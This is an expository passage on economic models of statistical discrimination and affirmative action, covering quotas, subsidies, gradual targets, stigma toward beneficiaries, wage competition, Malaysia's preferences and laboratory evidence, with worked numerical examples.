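The quota has the same weakness as the large payment to employers because it acts as a hidden subsidy. A regulator who pays employers sets the size of the payment and lets the acceptance rate adjust, whereas a quota fixes the acceptance rate, so the hidden subsidy rises as high as needed to reach it. In the example, equal rates require employers to behave as if they received 81% of x_u for each B. That lowers the standard to 0.25, where investing is worth about 9.4, so workers whose cost is 10 do not invest.

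In the main case of the three-result test, employers thought that 49% of B's were qualified and expected to lose about 1.6% of x_u on each B with an unclear result. Any payment above that amount but below x_u would make them accept B's with unclear results and still reject those who failed. Then 56% of B's would invest, the same share as among W's, and they would keep doing so after the payment ended. The quota instead made employers accept some B's who failed, as if the payment were the full x_u, and investment among B's fell to 44%.

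### When no B is accepted

Coate and Loury prefer paying workers, except when employers believe that no B is qualified and give none of them the good job. A B who expects no chance of the job gains nothing by investing, however large the promised reward. Paying employers doesn't work either. They still refuse every B if the payment is less than x_u, and if it is more, they want to accept every B, so nobody needs to invest. Coate and Loury say that in this case a quota "would seem to be the only way to make progress".

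How strict the exception is depends on the test and on how certain employers are. In the earlier example where B's started at zero, a perfect score proved that a worker was qualified. If employers there thought that even 1% of B's were qualified, they would accept the few with nearly perfect scores. A payment to employers of 10% of x_u would make the share they believe is qualified grow by about a tenth each round until it settled near 81%. That is well above the dividing line of five-eighths, so the gain would remain after the payment ended. A payment to workers would also work, but only if it exceeded half the value of the job.

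If even a perfect score leaves some doubt about whether a worker is qualified, an employer with a low enough opinion of B's accepts none of them, and a payment to workers has no effect. The quota avoids this problem, provided employers choose the B's with higher scores, because it forces them to place some B's whatever they believe.

### Paying for the investment itself

The more obvious subsidy would pay workers to become qualified. Coate and Loury agree that it would easily break the stereotype, and add that paying both groups to invest could make the whole market more efficient, because each worker who invests improves employers' opinion of the others. They rule it out because the regulator would have to observe who had invested, but could not easily monitor things like how hard someone studies at school.

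If the regulator could observe who becomes qualified, paying B's to do so would work even where employers accept none of them. In the example where no B's invest at first and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a government payment of 0.1 to each B who becomes qualified leads the tenth with the lowest costs to invest, although they expect no good job. Employers find a few qualified people with very high scores and begin to accept them, which encourages others to invest. By the eleventh round 65% of B's invest, and the government can stop paying.

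The assumption that a government cannot observe investment in skills fits work habits and effort at school well. But a government can see whether someone enrolled on a welding course, finished it and passed the final examination. If the examination measured the skill perfectly, employers could ask for the certificate too, and they would have no reason to guess a worker's skill from their group.

The assumption is harder to judge where the record shows only part of the investment. A payment for attending a course goes equally to those who study hard and those who only turn up, so it gives nobody who attends a reason to learn more. It can still help by covering costs that everyone who wants to learn must bear, such as fees or lost wages. A payment for passing comes closer to rewarding skill, but how close depends on how accurately the examination measures it. Coate and Loury's objection therefore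 rules out paying for effort but is much weaker against paying for training that ends in a reliable test. *Who Cares about Racial Inequality?* (Loury, 2000) uses the term "developmental affirmative action" for policies that concentrate on building skills, and Liu and colleagues study subsidised investment where an algorithm makes the decisions.

Even good training may take a long time to change employers' beliefs. Fang and Moro describe a model by Levin (2009) in which new workers arrive one at a time, so the skills of the whole workforce change slowly. In that model, discrimination can persist long after a policy gives the disadvantaged group better access to resources.

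### Targets that rise in steps

A regulator who does want to work through employers can start with a target below equal acceptance rates. In the Coate–Loury model, such a target is a quota with a lower number, and Fryer and Loury consider it a common mistake to think that affirmative action can involve goals and timetables but never quotas. American policy has used such targets. Under the Philadelphia Plan of the late 1960s, as Fang and Moro describe it, building contractors bidding for federal work had to submit schedules of how many minority workers they would hire. The ultimate goal was for black workers' share of each trade to match their 30% share of the area's workforce.

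*Antidiscrimination Enforcement and the Problem of Patronization* (Coate and Loury, 1993), a short paper published a few months before their main one, studies gradual targets. The setting is similar to that of the main paper, except that employers also dislike B's, as in Becker's theory. According to Fang and Moro's summary, targets that rise gradually might be more likely to eliminate the disparities than a demand for immediate proportional representation.

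Going slowly can help even in the main paper's model, which has no prejudiced employers. In the example with a job worth 25, employers think that only 20% of B's are qualified, but immediate parity forces them to accept 65%. They can do that only by lowering the standard to 0.24, which is so low that investing is worth less than 10.

If the regulator instead asks employers to accept at least 30% of B's, they lower the standard from 0.8 to 0.55, close to the point where the incentive to invest is strongest. 61% of B's then invest, and half the group passes. Employers revise their belief upwards, and in the next round they accept about two-thirds of B's by choice. If the regulator then raises the target to parity, employers lose nothing. Any first target between about 16% and 60% would work in this example, so the regulator doesn't need to know the workers' costs precisely.

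We can add prejudice to the example by assuming that each B in the good job causes the employer discomfort equivalent to losing 5% of x_u. This lowers the payoff ratio for B's, just as a subsidy would raise it. Before any policy, only 14% of B's are qualified. A first target of 30% still brings that share up to about 60%, where it remains after the regulator withdraws the target. But employers continue to hold B's to a slightly higher standard than W's, and 63% of B's get the good job compared with 65% of W's. The stereotype has gone, but this small gap will last as long as the employers' prejudice does.

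## What observers infer about those who were accepted

A quota, a subsidy or a rising target can change what employers think of B's as a group, but much of the argument over affirmative action concerns the particular B's who got the good job. In 1979 Antonin Scalia, then a law professor, asked readers to imagine choosing a brain surgeon from the recent graduates of a medical school that had admitted minority students with much lower grades and test scores than its other students. He argued that if they had only names and pictures to go on, the odds would favor avoiding the minority graduates.

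Coate and Loury's negative stereotype concerns the whole group, but the patient in Scalia's example wants to know what share of the accepted B's are qualified. That share can be very different, because acceptance is itself evidence of skill. Employers in the model don't need to know it, since they have seen each worker's signal. A colleague, a customer or a later employer may know only that someone is a B and has the good job. Stigma here means that such an observer thinks an accepted person is less likely to be qualified because of the person's group.

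### Two different shares

In the main case of the three-result test, every accepted B is qualified before the quota, because B's get the good job only if they pass. In the patronizing equilibrium under the quota, 86% of accepted W's are qualified, compared with 68% of accepted B's. Employers accept all qualified members of both groups in this equilibrium, so each percentage is the group's qualified share divided by its acceptance rate (56/64.8 for W's and 44/64.8 for B's).

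| | Qualified share of all B's | Qualified share of accepted B's | Qualified share of all W's | Qualified share of accepted W's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the quota | 49% | 100% | 56% | 86% |
| Quota that removes the stereotype (W's are 90% of workers) | 56% | 86% | 56% | 86% |
| Quota that leads to patronizing (W's are 95% of workers) | 44% | 68% | 56% | 86% |

Before the quota, employers think less of B's as a group, yet accepted B's are more likely to be qualified than accepted W's. Even the successful quota lowers the qualified share of accepted B's from 100% to 86%, because employers start giving B's with unclear results the same benefit of the doubt as W's. Anyone judging the quota by how B's perform in good jobs would see a decline, even though the stereotype had gone.

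The qualified share of all B's and the qualified share of accepted B's can also move in opposite directions while employers are patronizing B's. In the variant with a good job worth 0.65, the quota raises the share among all B's from 45.5% to 48%, but lowers it among accepted B's from 100% to 78%. Among accepted W's, 84% are qualified. Observers could therefore correctly report either a rise or a fall, depending on which group of B's they looked at.

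In the main patronizing case, most of the gap between 68% and 86% arises because employers accept B's who fail the test. If employers rejected those B's and 44% of all B's remained qualified, 80% of accepted B's would be qualified. The remaining six or seven points come from the fall in investment.

### Belief flipping

If employers hold a group to a higher standard in hiring, the members they hire may look better than other employees. *Belief Flipping in a Dynamic Model of Statistical Discrimination* (Fryer, 2007) studies this possibility by adding a promotion stage to the Coate–Loury model. An employer who discriminates against a group in hiring may later favour its hired members for promotion, and some of them may end up better off because of the initial discrimination.

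Suppose the firm also has a senior job, for which it needs to be 90% sure that a worker is qualified, and it learns nothing new about anyone after hiring. Before the quota, it would promote every accepted B and no accepted W. Under the patronizing quota, if the senior job required 80% certainty, the firm would instead promote the accepted W's and pass over the accepted B's. A rule that equalised hiring could therefore create a gap in promotion.

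However, workers who foresaw the promotion would have more reason to invest, which could remove the stereotype that caused the reversal. In the main case, if employers kept the same hiring rule, a promotion worth just over 2% as much as the first job would raise investment among B's above 50%, the level at which employers turn liberal. As Fang and Moro describe it, Fryer's analysis gives sufficient conditions for beliefs to flip, so it does not imply that they always do.

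A harsher standard for B's does not guarantee that accepted B's are more likely to be qualified than accepted W's. In the three-result example, every accepted B is qualified because the test is so coarse that an employer who distrusts unclear results has to require a pass. When scores vary smoothly, accepted B's can be less likely to be qualified. In the example with a job worth 25, employers set a standard of 0.4 for W's and 0.8 for B's, yet 78% of accepted W's are qualified and only 69% of accepted B's. The weakest accepted worker in each group has the same 50% chance of being qualified, but a larger share of accepted W's have a chance well above 50%.

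Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg (2019) found a reversal of this kind in a field experiment, reported in *The Dynamics of Discrimination*. They posted material on a large online platform where users evaluate each other's posts, and varied the gender and past evaluations attached to each account. Users rated women's posts lower than men's when the accounts had no evaluations, but favoured women's posts after a run of good evaluations. Bohren and colleagues conclude from their own model that biased beliefs caused the discrimination, whereas in Fryer's model beliefs can flip even though employers judge each group correctly. The experiment therefore supports the general pattern more than it supports Fryer's explanation.

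### Stereotypes without preferences

Krishnamurthy and Edlin (2014), in *Affirmative Action and Stereotypes in Higher Education Admissions*, show that admitting everyone on the same terms often fails to protect a school's minority graduates from negative stereotypes, contrary to what Scalia's argument seems to imply. In their model, a school admits applicants by score, and one group has worse scores because of disadvantages that began before anyone applied. The higher the score, the fewer disadvantaged applicants there are for each advantaged one. The model leaves out effort, so applicants cannot respond by working harder or less hard. Krishnamurthy and Edlin say that a negative stereotype exists when the admitted disadvantaged students' scores are lower than those of the admitted advantaged students across the whole distribution.

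If the school admits everyone above a single cut-off, the disadvantaged students it admits still tend to score just above it, while more of the others score far above it. A group-blind policy gives everyone with the same score the same chance of admission, so it multiplies the ratio of disadvantaged to advantaged students by the same constant at every score. If that ratio falls as scores rise among applicants, it also falls among the students admitted.

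To remove the stereotype, the school would have to hold disadvantaged applicants to a higher standard. Krishnamurthy and Edlin illustrate the drawback with a random sample of scores on the ACT, an American college admission test. Black students made up 17% of the test-takers and white students the rest. White students averaged 21.8 and black students 17.1. In the table, a hypothetical school admits 60% of the test-takers.

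| Admission policy | What it does to the stereotype | Black students' share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone needs at least 20 | Cuts the gap in average scores to 1.9 points | 5.3% |
| Black students face a higher cut-off, 22 against 20 | Roughly equalises average scores | 2.8% |
| Chances of admission differ by race at each score | Makes the two score distributions identical | 0.8% |

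Texas guarantees places at its public universities to students near the top of their high school class, whatever their race. Among freshmen who entered the University of Texas at Austin this way in 2009, white students averaged 1864 on the SAT, another admission test, and black students 1584, a gap of 280 points under a rule that ignored race. Among those who entered by other routes, the averages were 1914 and 1524, a gap of 390 points. Krishnamurthy and Edlin call the differences similar, though the second is about 40% larger.

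The contrast with Coate and Loury depends on whether the disadvantaged group can respond. In the three-result example, suppose employers began to treat both groups liberally while only 49% of B's were qualified. At first 83% of accepted B's would be qualified, against 86% of accepted W's, as Krishnamurthy and Edlin would predict. Then investment among B's would rise to 56% and the difference would disappear. Fair treatment in selection can close a gap caused by unfair treatment in selection, but it may do little about a gap that began in primary school.

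Krishnamurthy and Edlin also ask what a school should do if it has several goals. Suppose it values both equal cut-offs and a smaller gap in average scores among admitted students, with diminishing returns to each. Starting from equal cut-offs, raising the cut-off slightly for disadvantaged applicants departs very little from equal treatment but noticeably narrows the gap, so the school would choose to discriminate against them. If the school also values representation, it has a reason to lower their cut-off. Equal cut-offs are then best only if the reasons for raising and lowering it balance exactly. Otherwise, the school should prefer either some affirmative action or a harsher standard for disadvantaged applicants, which nobody advocates.

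This weakens the stigma argument for group-blind admission, but it does not defeat the whole case for the policy. Someone can hold that equal treatment comes before every other goal, which Krishnamurthy and Edlin think best describes what most supporters of group-blind admission believe. They also accept that a firm rule against treating disadvantaged applicants worse than others would lead the school in their two-goal case to set equal cut-offs.

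### Doubts about who owes a place to the policy

Their result does not cover doubts caused solely by racial preferences. Justice Clarence Thomas raised these doubts in *Grutter v. Bollinger*, the 2003 Supreme Court case about admission to the University of Michigan's law school. When black people reach high positions, he wrote, others can ask whether their skin colour helped, and "The question itself is the stigma." On this view, the question harms even fully qualified graduates, and people would stop asking it only if preferences ended. Krishnamurthy and Edlin reply that this definition of stigma is incomplete. They argue that observers treat admission as evidence of underlying ability, so they would still have reason to compare the groups' abilities if nobody had received a preference.

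The share of accepted B's who owe their jobs to a preference depends on whether they are compared with W's or with B's under no quota. In the patronizing equilibrium, 48% of accepted B's passed the test, 38% had unclear results and 15% failed. If these applicants had been W's, employers would have rejected only those who failed. Without the quota, employers would also have rejected the B's with unclear results, so 52% hold jobs they would not otherwise have got. An observer who sees neither the scores nor the rule can't tell which B's these are, and has to apply the same 68% to all of them.

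Many people also overestimate how common preferences are. Fryer and Loury (2005), in *Affirmative Action and Its Mythology*, calculated from a national survey in 2000 that 40% of white American adults thought it likely that a college had rejected them, or someone they knew, because it had admitted an unqualified black applicant. Yet Thomas Kane had found racial preferences only at the most selective fifth of colleges. Suppose such a college admits 20 of 100 applicants, and three of the 20 are black or Hispanic. Even if all three were admitted because of preferences, at most three of the 80 rejected applicants lost a place as a result. Kane compared this to a parking space reserved for disabled drivers, which many passing drivers resent even though only one of them could have parked there.

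The survey figure is slightly less damning than it looks, because respondents answered for themselves and everyone they knew, and someone with many acquaintances might well know one such applicant. Still, if suspicion depends on how much preference people imagine, accepted students may face it even at a college that gives no preference.

Fryer and Loury also cite a survey experiment by Paul Sniderman and Thomas Piazza, who asked similar groups of white people about black people after mentioning affirmative action to only one of the groups. Those who heard the mention were significantly more likely to agree with statements such as "most blacks are lazy". This is a belief about black people in general, and the respondents had learned nothing about anyone's performance, so they are unlikely to have inferred it from lower standards. Resentment is a more natural explanation.

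### How people judge beneficiaries

*The Stigma of Affirmative Action* (Leslie, Mayer and Kravitz, 2014) combined 45 samples from 35 papers, covering 6,432 people. Most of the studies were laboratory experiments that varied whether participants believed an affirmative action plan was in place, or how strong it was. A few were field studies that asked employees to what extent their organisation had such a plan. Leslie and colleagues expected a plan to lower ratings of performance in two ways. It might suggest that a group needs help, which makes its members seem less competent, and it helps them compete for jobs, which makes them seem less warm. The combined results supported both explanations.

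The individual studies are less consistent. Of the 20 that measured how competent other people thought the beneficiaries were, 12 found a clear negative effect, four found mixed results and four found no significant effect. The psychologist Madeline Heilman and her colleagues ran eight of the 20, and seven of those found a clear effect, compared with five of the 12 by other researchers. Two of six studies found a clear effect on perceived warmth, and six of 13 found one on performance ratings. Counting significant results is a crude method, since small studies often miss real effects, but the difference between Heilman's group and the others suggests that the result depends partly on how researchers set up the experiment.

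The type of plan also matters. Some plans only widen recruitment, some use group membership to choose between equally qualified candidates, and some accept a less qualified candidate who meets a minimum. Most of the experiments used the last and strongest type, or a vague description that left participants to guess. Other work cited by Krishnamurthy and Edlin finds that people's doubts about beneficiaries depend on how fair they think the procedure was. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about programmes that only recruit more widely.

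### How beneficiaries judge themselves

Heilman's best-known experiments study the beneficiaries' own reactions. *Do Findings from Laboratory Experiments on Preferential Selection Generalize to Cognitively-Oriented Tasks?* (Kausel, Slaughter and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual design in detail. A participant and a second person, who secretly works for the experimenter, both take a test of communication skills. The experimenter always makes the participant the leader, who sits back to back with the other person and explains how to draw three complicated geometric figures. The experimenter tells some participants that they lead because they scored higher. Others hear that scores usually decide, but that too few people of their sex have signed up, so they will lead because they are a woman or a man. Afterwards, all the participants rate themselves.

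In the 1987 version, women who thought they had been given the role because of their sex rated their own leadership ability and performance lower than did women who thought they had earned it, and were less keen to go on leading. In a 1991 study, such women also chose less demanding tasks afterwards. The reason men were given for their selection did not affect their ratings or choices. Heilman's explanation is that many women already doubted themselves in a role that people associate with men, and those selected by preference did not get the good test result that would have reassured them.

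Leslie and colleagues argue that a plan can create a stereotype about any group it targets, even one usually thought competent. The results for men in Heilman's experiments are evidence against that, at least for self-doubt. They suggest that a preference does most harm where doubt already exists, and that it works partly by withholding information. People in the comparison group were told they had outscored a rival, which few people hired in the ordinary way ever learn. The difference between the groups therefore reflects both the harm of a preference and the benefit of good news. An employer could provide that good news by telling people hired under a plan how well they did.

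Self-ratings may not reflect performance either. Kausel and colleagues gave 513 people a test of cognitive ability, randomly told them they had qualified for a further task because of merit, gender or race, then measured their speed and accuracy at proofreading a text. People told they had qualified because of gender did as well as those told they had qualified on merit. Among those told that race was the reason, Black and Hispanic participants worked more slowly than white and Asian participants but made fewer mistakes. A follow-up with 252 people found that Black and Hispanic participants chosen by race were more concerned with avoiding failure, which would explain their slower, more accurate work.

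Stewart and Shapiro got a more unexpected result in 2000, when they repeated Heilman's leadership task with race as the reason for selection. African American participants who were told that they had got the role because of their race, and then that they had done badly, rated their own abilities highest of all. Stewart and Shapiro thought these participants were protecting their self-esteem. Kausel and colleagues suggest instead that there is no strong stereotype about African Americans' ability to lead, so participants had no earlier doubt for the preference to confirm.

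Leslie and colleagues wanted companies to run their affirmative action programmes better rather than abandon them, according to the University of Michigan's *How companies can minimize the stigma of affirmative action* (2014), a summary of their work. They also wanted researchers to study the benefits, such as senior minority role models, alongside the harm.

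## What changes when wages, employers' investment or information respond

In the Coate–Loury model, a quota can change only the standards that employers set. The wage for the good job is fixed, employers do nothing for a group beyond accepting or rejecting its members, and neither group's costs depend on the other group. Later economists dropped these assumptions one at a time. A quota works better under some of these changes and worse under others, and under one it can make the group it favours poorer.

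### When firms compete on pay

Moro and Norman (1999), in *Affirmative Action in a Competitive Economy*, kept the hidden investment and the noisy test but let two firms compete for workers by announcing a wage for every test score. To produce anything, each firm needs workers for both a complex task, which only qualified people can do, and a simple one, which anybody can do.

In Coate and Loury's model, an unqualified worker assigned to the complex task earns as much as a qualified one. If competing firms instead pay more for higher scores, qualified workers earn more on average even within that task. Placing more B's there should then make investing more attractive to them, so there was reason to hope that competition would make the quota work.

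Suppose a qualified worker adds 100 in the complex task, an unqualified worker adds nothing there, and anyone adds 50 in the simple task. Without a quota, the simple task pays everyone 50, and the complex task pays what the firm expects the worker to add, so a worker who is 70% likely to be qualified earns 70 there.

Now each firm must employ B's and W's in each task in proportion to their numbers. Let B's be 20% of workers, and suppose that to comply, firms accept B's for the complex task if they have at least a 10% chance of being qualified, but require at least 60% for W's. If the simple task still paid 50, B's just above the cut-off would earn 10 in the complex task, while B's with worse scores would earn 50 in the simple one. A rival firm could then hire the B's just above the cut-off for slightly more than 10 and give them simple work in place of the B's earning 50. This competition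 pushes the simple wage for B's down to 10. W's in the simple task earn 60, the same as the weakest W in the complex one.

A firm then makes 40 on each B in the simple task and loses 10 on each W, so with four W's for every B it breaks even on that task. Normally another firm would bid for workers who earn so much less than they produce, but the quota stops it from hiring more B's for simple work unless it also hires four overpaid W's for each one.

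Low pay for simple work gives B's a stronger reason to move out of it, so the quota usually raises their incentive to invest and lowers that of W's. Moro and Norman show that more B's invest in any equilibrium with the quota than in the worst equilibrium without it. In Coate and Loury's model, by contrast, the quota could leave B's less qualified than before.

Affirmative action still doesn't guarantee equality. If no B's were qualified, firms would expect B's to produce nothing in the complex task, so B's would earn nothing whatever their test scores, and none would gain by investing. If a few were qualified, investing would bring a small gain, and those few might be exactly the workers whose costs were below it. Moro and Norman prove that, for any production technology, test and group sizes, an unequal equilibrium can survive under some distribution of investment costs.

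Such an equilibrium can leave every B poorer. Suppose 2% of B's become qualified whatever happens, and the rest would invest only for a gain of more than 20, which W's can expect but B's cannot. Suppose also that a qualified worker is only five times as likely as an unqualified one to get a perfect score. A B with a perfect score then has about a 9% chance of being qualified. Without the quota, firms give all B's simple work at a wage of 50. The quota moves some B's to the complex task, but the best-paid of them earns about 9 and the others earn less. Even if the value of a qualified worker doubled, no B would earn as much as 19. Output falls too, because most of the B's moved to the complex task can't do it.

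The result reverses if the remaining B's would invest for a very small gain. The quota then gives them that gain, and the unequal equilibrium disappears. If B's are the smaller group, the only remaining equilibrium treats both groups equally, and all B's are better off.

The loss to B's depends on firms paying them less than W's for the same simple work. Coate and Loury fixed wages because American law forbids this, so the danger is greatest where equal-pay rules are weak or easy to evade. Fang and Moro suggest that a quota combined with a rule equalising average pay in each task would rule out unequal outcomes between the groups, though they doubt it would be easy to apply in a more complicated market. Moro and Norman had earlier considered a quota for the complex task alone, combined with a ban on unequal pay in the simple one. They found that unless the groups invested equally, no set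 of wages would be stable, because some firm could always profit by changing its offers. They were unwilling to count that as a success for the policy.

Competition also gives W's a stake in how many B's invest, because W's earn more from qualified labour when it is scarcer. In a companion paper, Moro and Norman observe that reaching parity may require making the dominant group worse off. Scarcity makes group size matter as well. If firms confine a large group to simple work, simple labour becomes plentiful and qualified labour valuable, until firms profit from trying some of the excluded workers in the complex task. Fang and Moro suggest that this may be why South Africa's white minority relied on apartheid laws to keep the black majority in low-paid work.

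### When the preferred jobs do not use the skill

In 1971 Malaysia's government began the New Economic Policy. According to Lee (2022), it promoted the majority group, the Bumiputera, in higher education, senior occupations, business and the ownership of wealth. The policy officially ended in 1990, but the preferences continue. Fang and Moro report that in practice only Malays could get the relatively well-paid public jobs. Yet the wage gap between Chinese and Malay workers, after narrowing, began to widen, which is a puzzle for supporters of preferences.

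*Government-Mandated Discriminatory Policies* (Fang and Norman, 2006) models an economy in which private firms compete for workers whose skill they can't observe directly. The government pays a good wage but has no use for the skill, and it hires a fixed share of applicants from the majority and none from the minority.

For illustration, let a skilled worker produce 8 in a private firm and an unskilled worker produce nothing. A test identifies both kinds of worker correctly 60% of the time, and workers' costs of becoming skilled are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A public job pays 5, more than any private firm offers, so everyone in the majority applies.

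| Chance of a public job | Share who become skilled | Average private wage | Average pay in both sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the excluded minority) | 22.8% | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 10% | 14.9% | 1.19 | 1.57 |
| 20% | 5.4% | 0.44 | 1.35 |
| 25% | 0% | 0 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 0% | 0 | 2.00 |

A 10% chance of a public job lowers the share of skilled workers in the majority by about a third. Skill raises pay only in private firms, so the direct effect is to cut the gain from it by a tenth. But as fewer people become skilled, firms judge everyone in the group less likely to be skilled and pay less for a good test result, which discourages more of them from becoming skilled. The majority ends up with lower average pay than the group excluded from public jobs, unless its chance of getting one is above about 36%.

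The result holds only if the test is fairly inaccurate. If the test were right three-quarters of the time or more, a worker's own skill would count for more and the group's reputation for less, and under Fang and Norman's conditions a small preference would no longer leave the majority behind.

This preference does worse than Coate and Loury's quota in one way, because a quota still lets employers choose the B's with the best scores, while the government here in effect hires at random. A preference for jobs that use the skill would not have the same effect. The widening gap in Malaysia fits the theory, but the New Economic Policy also changed access to universities and company ownership, so the wage figures alone can't show that public jobs caused the gap to widen.

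### When employers have to invest too

In Coate and Loury's model, workers either invest or don't. Craig and Fryer report in *Complementary Bias* (2017) that Joseph Altonji and Rebecca Blank showed in 1999 that patronizing equilibria disappear if workers can choose how much to invest. That result strengthens the case for a quota, but Craig and Fryer's own change to the model does not.

In one extension of the model, employers also invest, by paying to make the workplace suitable for a particular group, for example through flexible hours for women or networks for minority staff. Workers can't observe this investment, just as employers can't observe skill. Each side sees a noisy signal about the other, then workers decide whether to apply and employers decide whom to hire. A worker gains from a job in a suitable workplace and loses from a job in an unsuitable one.

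Workers now expect to gain more from becoming qualified if they think more employers have adapted, and employers expect to gain more from adapting if they think more workers are qualified. Pessimism on either side can therefore sustain a bad equilibrium. Craig and Fryer imagine that American employers dropped their prejudices after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but that black workers, after generations of exclusion, didn't believe they had. The workers would not have invested, and employers would have concluded that the old stereotype was right.

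In the numerical example, a worker gains 3 from a job in a suitable workplace and loses 1 in an unsuitable one. An employer gains 6 from a qualified hire and loses 2 on an unqualified one. Each side's signal is clear half the time, and investment costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for both workers and employers. If the two groups are the same size, each has two lasting outcomes. Either all workers and employers invest, or none do.

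Now suppose B's are only 20% of workers. Adapting a workplace costs the same however many people benefit, so employers gain less from doing it for a small group. Even if every B were qualified, only 60% of employers would adapt. Then only 80% of B's would invest, so only 46% of employers would adapt, and the decline would continue until no B's invested and no employers adapted. In this example, that happens whenever B's make up less than about 24% of workers. This disadvantage for small groups depends on the cost being fixed, and it would be smaller if employers paid to adapt for each person they hired.

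A quota can do little here if it only requires employers to make offers to the same share of applicants from each group, because an employer with no B applicants complies without hiring any. Where a few B's do apply, the rule can make things worse. An employer that used to gain from the occasional qualified B must now make offers to many unqualified ones, so it loses money on the group and stops trying to attract B's.

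Craig and Fryer also consider a stricter quota, which requires employers to hire the two groups in proportion to their numbers. This rules out an outcome in which W's invest and no B does. It guarantees equal beliefs if workers can see almost perfectly whether an employer has adapted and a version of Coate and Loury's condition (5) holds. But employers who can't persuade any B's to apply can comply only by hiring no W's either, so the quota can harm W's without helping B's.

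Paying workers, which Coate and Loury generally preferred to paying employers, also becomes risky. If B's receive a payment large enough to cover the loss from working in an unsuitable workplace, they apply everywhere. Adapting their workplaces then brings employers no extra applicants, so none of them adapt.

Craig and Fryer conclude that a policy has to work on workers and employers together, and they propose that the government insure both. It would pay those who appeared to have invested, judging by its own noisy evidence. One version offers a job to any worker who seems qualified but whom an employer has turned down. If workers and employers trust the promise, both invest, and in the version for workers the government may never have to pay. In their model this does at least as well as any other policy and never harms the group it is meant to help. But if the groups differ in size, the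 government has to subsidise investment permanently to keep them equal, whereas an ideal temporary quota would end.

The proposal also assumes that the government can get some evidence of investment, which Coate and Loury doubted. In practice, training programmes come closest to the proposal. Craig and Fryer compare Job Corps, an American residential programme with little involvement from employers, with WorkAdvance, where employers help design the training. In randomised trials Job Corps raised earnings by about 4% a year after the programme, and WorkAdvance by 14%. The comparison fits the theory, but Craig and Fryer acknowledge that the programmes differ in many other ways.

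### When the groups share friends or employers

People learn from classmates and neighbours, but in Coate and Loury's model a person's peers don't affect the cost of acquiring skill. Shubham Chaudhuri and Rajiv Sethi studied a model in which they do, and found that integrating the two groups can remove the bad equilibrium.

Suppose that, in the three-result test, the good job is worth 0.35 and each worker's cost falls by half the share of the worker's friends who are qualified. If B's and W's mix only with their own group, 56% of W's and 49% of B's invest, as in the main case. Employers give the benefit of the doubt only to groups that are at least 50% qualified.

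If people now choose friends without regard to group, and W's are 90% of the population, about 55% of everyone's friends are qualified. That lowers the cost of investing for B's enough that 52% of them invest. Employers then start to accept B's with unclear test results, and the share of B's who invest rises to 56%. The stereotype disappears without a quota or any other pressure on employers.

Integration can also hurt W's without helping B's. If employers gave a group the benefit of the doubt only when at least 55% of its members were qualified, and W's were 60% of the population, integration would raise the qualified share of B's to 51% but lower that of W's to just under 55%. Employers would then stop giving W's the benefit of the doubt, and the qualified share of both groups would end up at 49%.

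A patronizing quota also does more damage in a segregated society, where B's mix only with each other. There, each percentage point the quota takes off the direct reward for investing lowers the share of B's who invest by two points, because each B who gives up investing makes it harder for the others. In the integrated population with few B's, the share falls by barely more than one point.

The groups also affect each other in *A Search Model of Statistical Discrimination*, described earlier, where qualified men and women choose between taking a poor job and waiting for a better one. Equal treatment can be unstable in this model. Suppose qualified men and women are both undecided about whether to take poor jobs, and the pool of unemployed men happens to become slightly better qualified. Employers lower their standard for men, so men prefer to wait. Women meet the good employers at the same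 rate but face a higher standard, so they prefer to take the poor jobs, and the difference between the two pools grows. One numerical example has only one equilibrium when employers ignore sex but also has unequal equilibria when they don't. The case for a quota is stronger here than in Coate and Loury's model, because a quota removes the unequal equilibria and equality may not survive without one. Like Coate and Loury's model, however, the search model keeps wages fixed.

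### When attention creates the evidence

In the Coate–Loury model, employers receive a free signal of fixed accuracy about every worker. In Echenique and Li's model, described earlier, the employer pays for information, and a quota removes discrimination but may leave neither worker with a reason to try. On a website where buyers rate sellers, the evidence about sellers comes from the buyers' own choices.

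Che and colleagues study such a market. Sellers are good or bad, and their quality changes over time for reasons that have nothing to do with their group. A rating says which kind a seller appeared to be, and each sale gives the market a chance to correct a mistaken rating. Let δ be the rate at which sellers switch between good and bad, ψ the rate at which well-rated sellers make sales, and α the chance that a sale corrects a wrong rating. The share of well-rated sellers who really are good is then

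1 − δ/(2δ + αψ).

Suppose a seller's quality changes once a year on average, and each sale has a 50% chance of correcting a mistaken rating. If well-rated sellers make 20 sales a year in one group and 4 in the other, about 92% of them are good in the first group and 75% in the second. Buyers are therefore right to prefer well-rated sellers from the first group, but only because they have tested that group's sellers more often.

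The same process does not create a lasting difference between groups among badly rated sellers. If buyers pay more attention to badly rated sellers in one group, they find and promote the good ones, which lowers the average quality of those left with a bad rating. Buyers then lose interest in them, and the difference in attention disappears. The discrimination therefore falls on sellers with good ratings.

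Better technology can make discrimination worse, because a discriminatory equilibrium exists when buyers can find sellers easily and each sale corrects ratings moderately well. A new platform might therefore start out fair because it works poorly, and discrimination might emerge as it improves.

A rule that equalised sales between well-rated sellers in the two groups would do better here than Coate and Loury's quota. The share of good sellers depends only on how often they sell, so equal sales would make the two groups' ratings equally reliable. Sellers don't choose their quality in this model, so the rule could not discourage them from improving the way a patronizing quota does. However, it might have to be permanent, because once the rule ended, a small shift in buyers' attention could bring the old pattern back.

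## Whether people invest as the model predicts

In the Coate–Loury model, a group's bad reputation lasts because employers' doubts discourage its members from investing. A quota can fail because a very low standard discourages them too. Researchers have tested both claims, mostly with students in laboratories and children in schools. The evidence that doubt discourages people is stronger than the evidence that an easy standard does.

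### Doubt and investment

Researchers cannot tell from ordinary employment records whether employers' doubts about a group lower its investment, because the records don't include employers' beliefs, and a group that invests less may also differ in schooling or wealth. In a laboratory, they can create groups that differ only in name. Anderson and Haupert (1999) and Fryer, Goeree and Holt (2005) turned the model's main mechanisms into classroom games. Dianat and colleagues based a larger experiment, with green and purple workers, partly on those games.

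In each round, a worker decides whether to invest in a skill while a firm decides whether to hire the worker, and neither sees the other's choice. If the firm hires, investing gains the worker 400 points minus the cost of the skill. If the firm does not hire, investing loses the worker 200 points plus that cost. The firm gains 400 points by hiring someone who has invested and loses 800 by hiring someone who has not. Even if the skill were free, a worker should invest only when the chance of being hired is above one in three. The firm should hire only when it thinks at least two-thirds of workers of the same colour invest.

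At first, purple workers faced such a high cost that investing was never profitable. The experimenters then made the costs equal. Everyone could still see a running average of how often workers of each colour had invested and been hired. In almost all sessions, firms kept hiring purple workers significantly less often and purple workers kept investing less, so each side had judged the other correctly.

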